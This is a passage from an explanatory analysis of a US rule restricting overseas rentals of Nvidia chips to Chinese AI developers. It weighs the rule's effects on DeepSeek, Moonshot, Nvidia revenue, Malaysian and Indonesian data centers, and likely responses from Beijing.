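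Chinese chips may become good enough for training sooner than one would expect from their numbers. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's chips. A successful run would show that a leading developer can train a large model without Nvidia's best hardware. Paul Triolo told Lin that 2027 would be "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at performance close to that of leading Western developers. Chan expects the gap with the best American models to widen at first, though he thinks Chinese developers could become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

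Some developers will have more difficulty than others. Zhipu and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei to adapt their software, while Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on chips abroad. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training to China and keep inference overseas. Developers could then use their smuggled Nvidia chips for training and stay within the rule's limit by spreading inference over many small clusters.

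### The case for restricting rentals

Supporters of restrictions argue that renting helps Chinese companies compete with American developers. Miller calls the extra computing power crucial to Chinese technology companies. Tan describes a commercial version of this argument, in which Chinese companies use American chips to match American models sooner, perhaps at lower cost, and then take customers from American companies around the world.

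Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the main example. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, a Council on Foreign Relations discussion between Froman and McGuire, McGuire called it probably the most capable Chinese model. He cited a joint American and British government assessment that it was about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities. The White House claims that Moonshot used restricted chips in Thailand. If so, K3 is a product of foreign computing power, though Moonshot may also have used bought or smuggled chips.

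The evidence that rentals supply a great deal of computing power is stronger than the evidence about any one model. Restrictions are more likely to make models like K3 less frequent than to prevent them, because a final training run needs only a few thousand Blackwell chips.

Tan thinks restrictions would strengthen the American position in trade talks most if they covered chips slightly better than China's own. But Beijing has repeatedly told companies to limit their purchases of American chips, so it may refuse to concede much in exchange for licenses, even when Chinese developers are short of computing power.

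### The case for allowing them

The argument for allowing rentals is that the chips stay outside China, where the United States can cut off access to them. Miller notes that some analysts saw Chinese dependence on rentals as a possible source of leverage. The reported effect on Moonshot's releases suggests that the dependence was real. But the leverage works only if the United States is willing to use it, and Chinese companies would keep the models they have already trained.

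Renting would have been safer for the United States if it had replaced smuggling, but Chinese companies did both. The rule could now push some customers back to smugglers, especially customers that need Blackwell chips for training. Smugglers would have to bring in far more hardware than before to replace the lost rented capacity, and prosecutors and Nvidia were watching them more closely.

Supporters also say rentals are visible. This is most convincing for American cloud companies, because US agencies can collect information from them. It is much less convincing for the operators in Southeast Asia that supplied most of the known capacity. Malaysia's trade ministry had no details about operators' Chinese customers when the rule took effect, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Operators had never been required to provide those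 details, and many had signed confidentiality agreements. A colocation company may not even know who uses the servers in its building.

The rule could improve visibility by making operators answer questions about their customers, and Malaysia plans to require data centers to disclose how many controlled chips they import. The rule could also reduce visibility if customers move to brokers and front companies. A limit with reporting but no ban, similar to the Biden administration's 2024 proposal, would have preserved more of the benefit of watching Chinese developers but would not have reduced their computing power.

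#### Revenue and Chinese chips

Restrictions cost American companies some sales. Engadget reports that Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, 72 percent more than the year before, though that total covers far more than chips rented to Chinese companies. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell most of the affected hardware elsewhere. The loss could become serious if supply catches up with demand, or if the license requirements also drive away buyers who have no connection to China.

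Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues more broadly that China should stay reliant on American technology instead of developing chips outside American control. Mike Kuiken, the vice chair of a congressional commission on China, replied in the Journal that Beijing has already decided it cannot depend on other countries' technology. The record mostly supports Kuiken. In August 2025, when renting abroad was legal and growing, Beijing told companies to stop ordering Nvidia chips, so access to rented chips did not lead it to give up on domestic ones.

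Huang's argument is stronger for companies than for the government. A developer that can rent Nvidia chips in Johor has less reason to spend months rewriting its software for Huawei's. Rui Ma, the founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, told the Journal that tighter controls could make Chinese companies take domestic chips more seriously, but that progress would "take a while". Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so extra demand will not produce many more chips in 2027. Better software and more investment could matter several years later, after the delay ChinaTalk has estimated.

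#### The host countries

Malaysia has chosen to comply. Its investment and trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data center operators to follow American rules or not operate in the country, Mustaffa reports. Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expect demand for data centers to stay strong but to come increasingly from American customers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). American demand would limit the losses for builders and landlords, but not for small local cloud companies whose customers are Chinese.

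Uncertainty could hurt Indonesia more because its industry is younger. In CNA's *US AI chip export curbs*, analysts said investors might postpone decisions or build more gradually until the licensing requirements were clearer. The Jakarta Post editorial *Chip diplomacy* (2026) warned that the country could become collateral damage in a contest it has little control over. It reported $10.7 billion of investment in the first nine months of 2026 in a category made up largely of data centers.

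American customers may not replace the lost Chinese tenants in Malaysia and Indonesia. The editorial also reports that President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers overseas. If he imposed one, both countries could lose American investment soon after losing Chinese tenants. They would then have more reason to consider Chinese hardware, though Chinese manufacturers have little to sell them for now.

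#### Beijing's response

China's commerce ministry called the rule an abuse of export controls. The foreign ministry said it violated understandings between the two countries and warned of "necessary measures", VOA reports. The threat is credible because China restricted rare earths in 2025. Tan notes that China controls 93 percent of the world's magnet manufacturing. Retaliation on that scale could hurt the United States more than the rentals benefited it.

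Beijing also has a reason not to oppose the rule. ChinaTalk suggests that Xi Jinping might not mind it, because it pushes companies toward the domestic chips his government wants them to buy.
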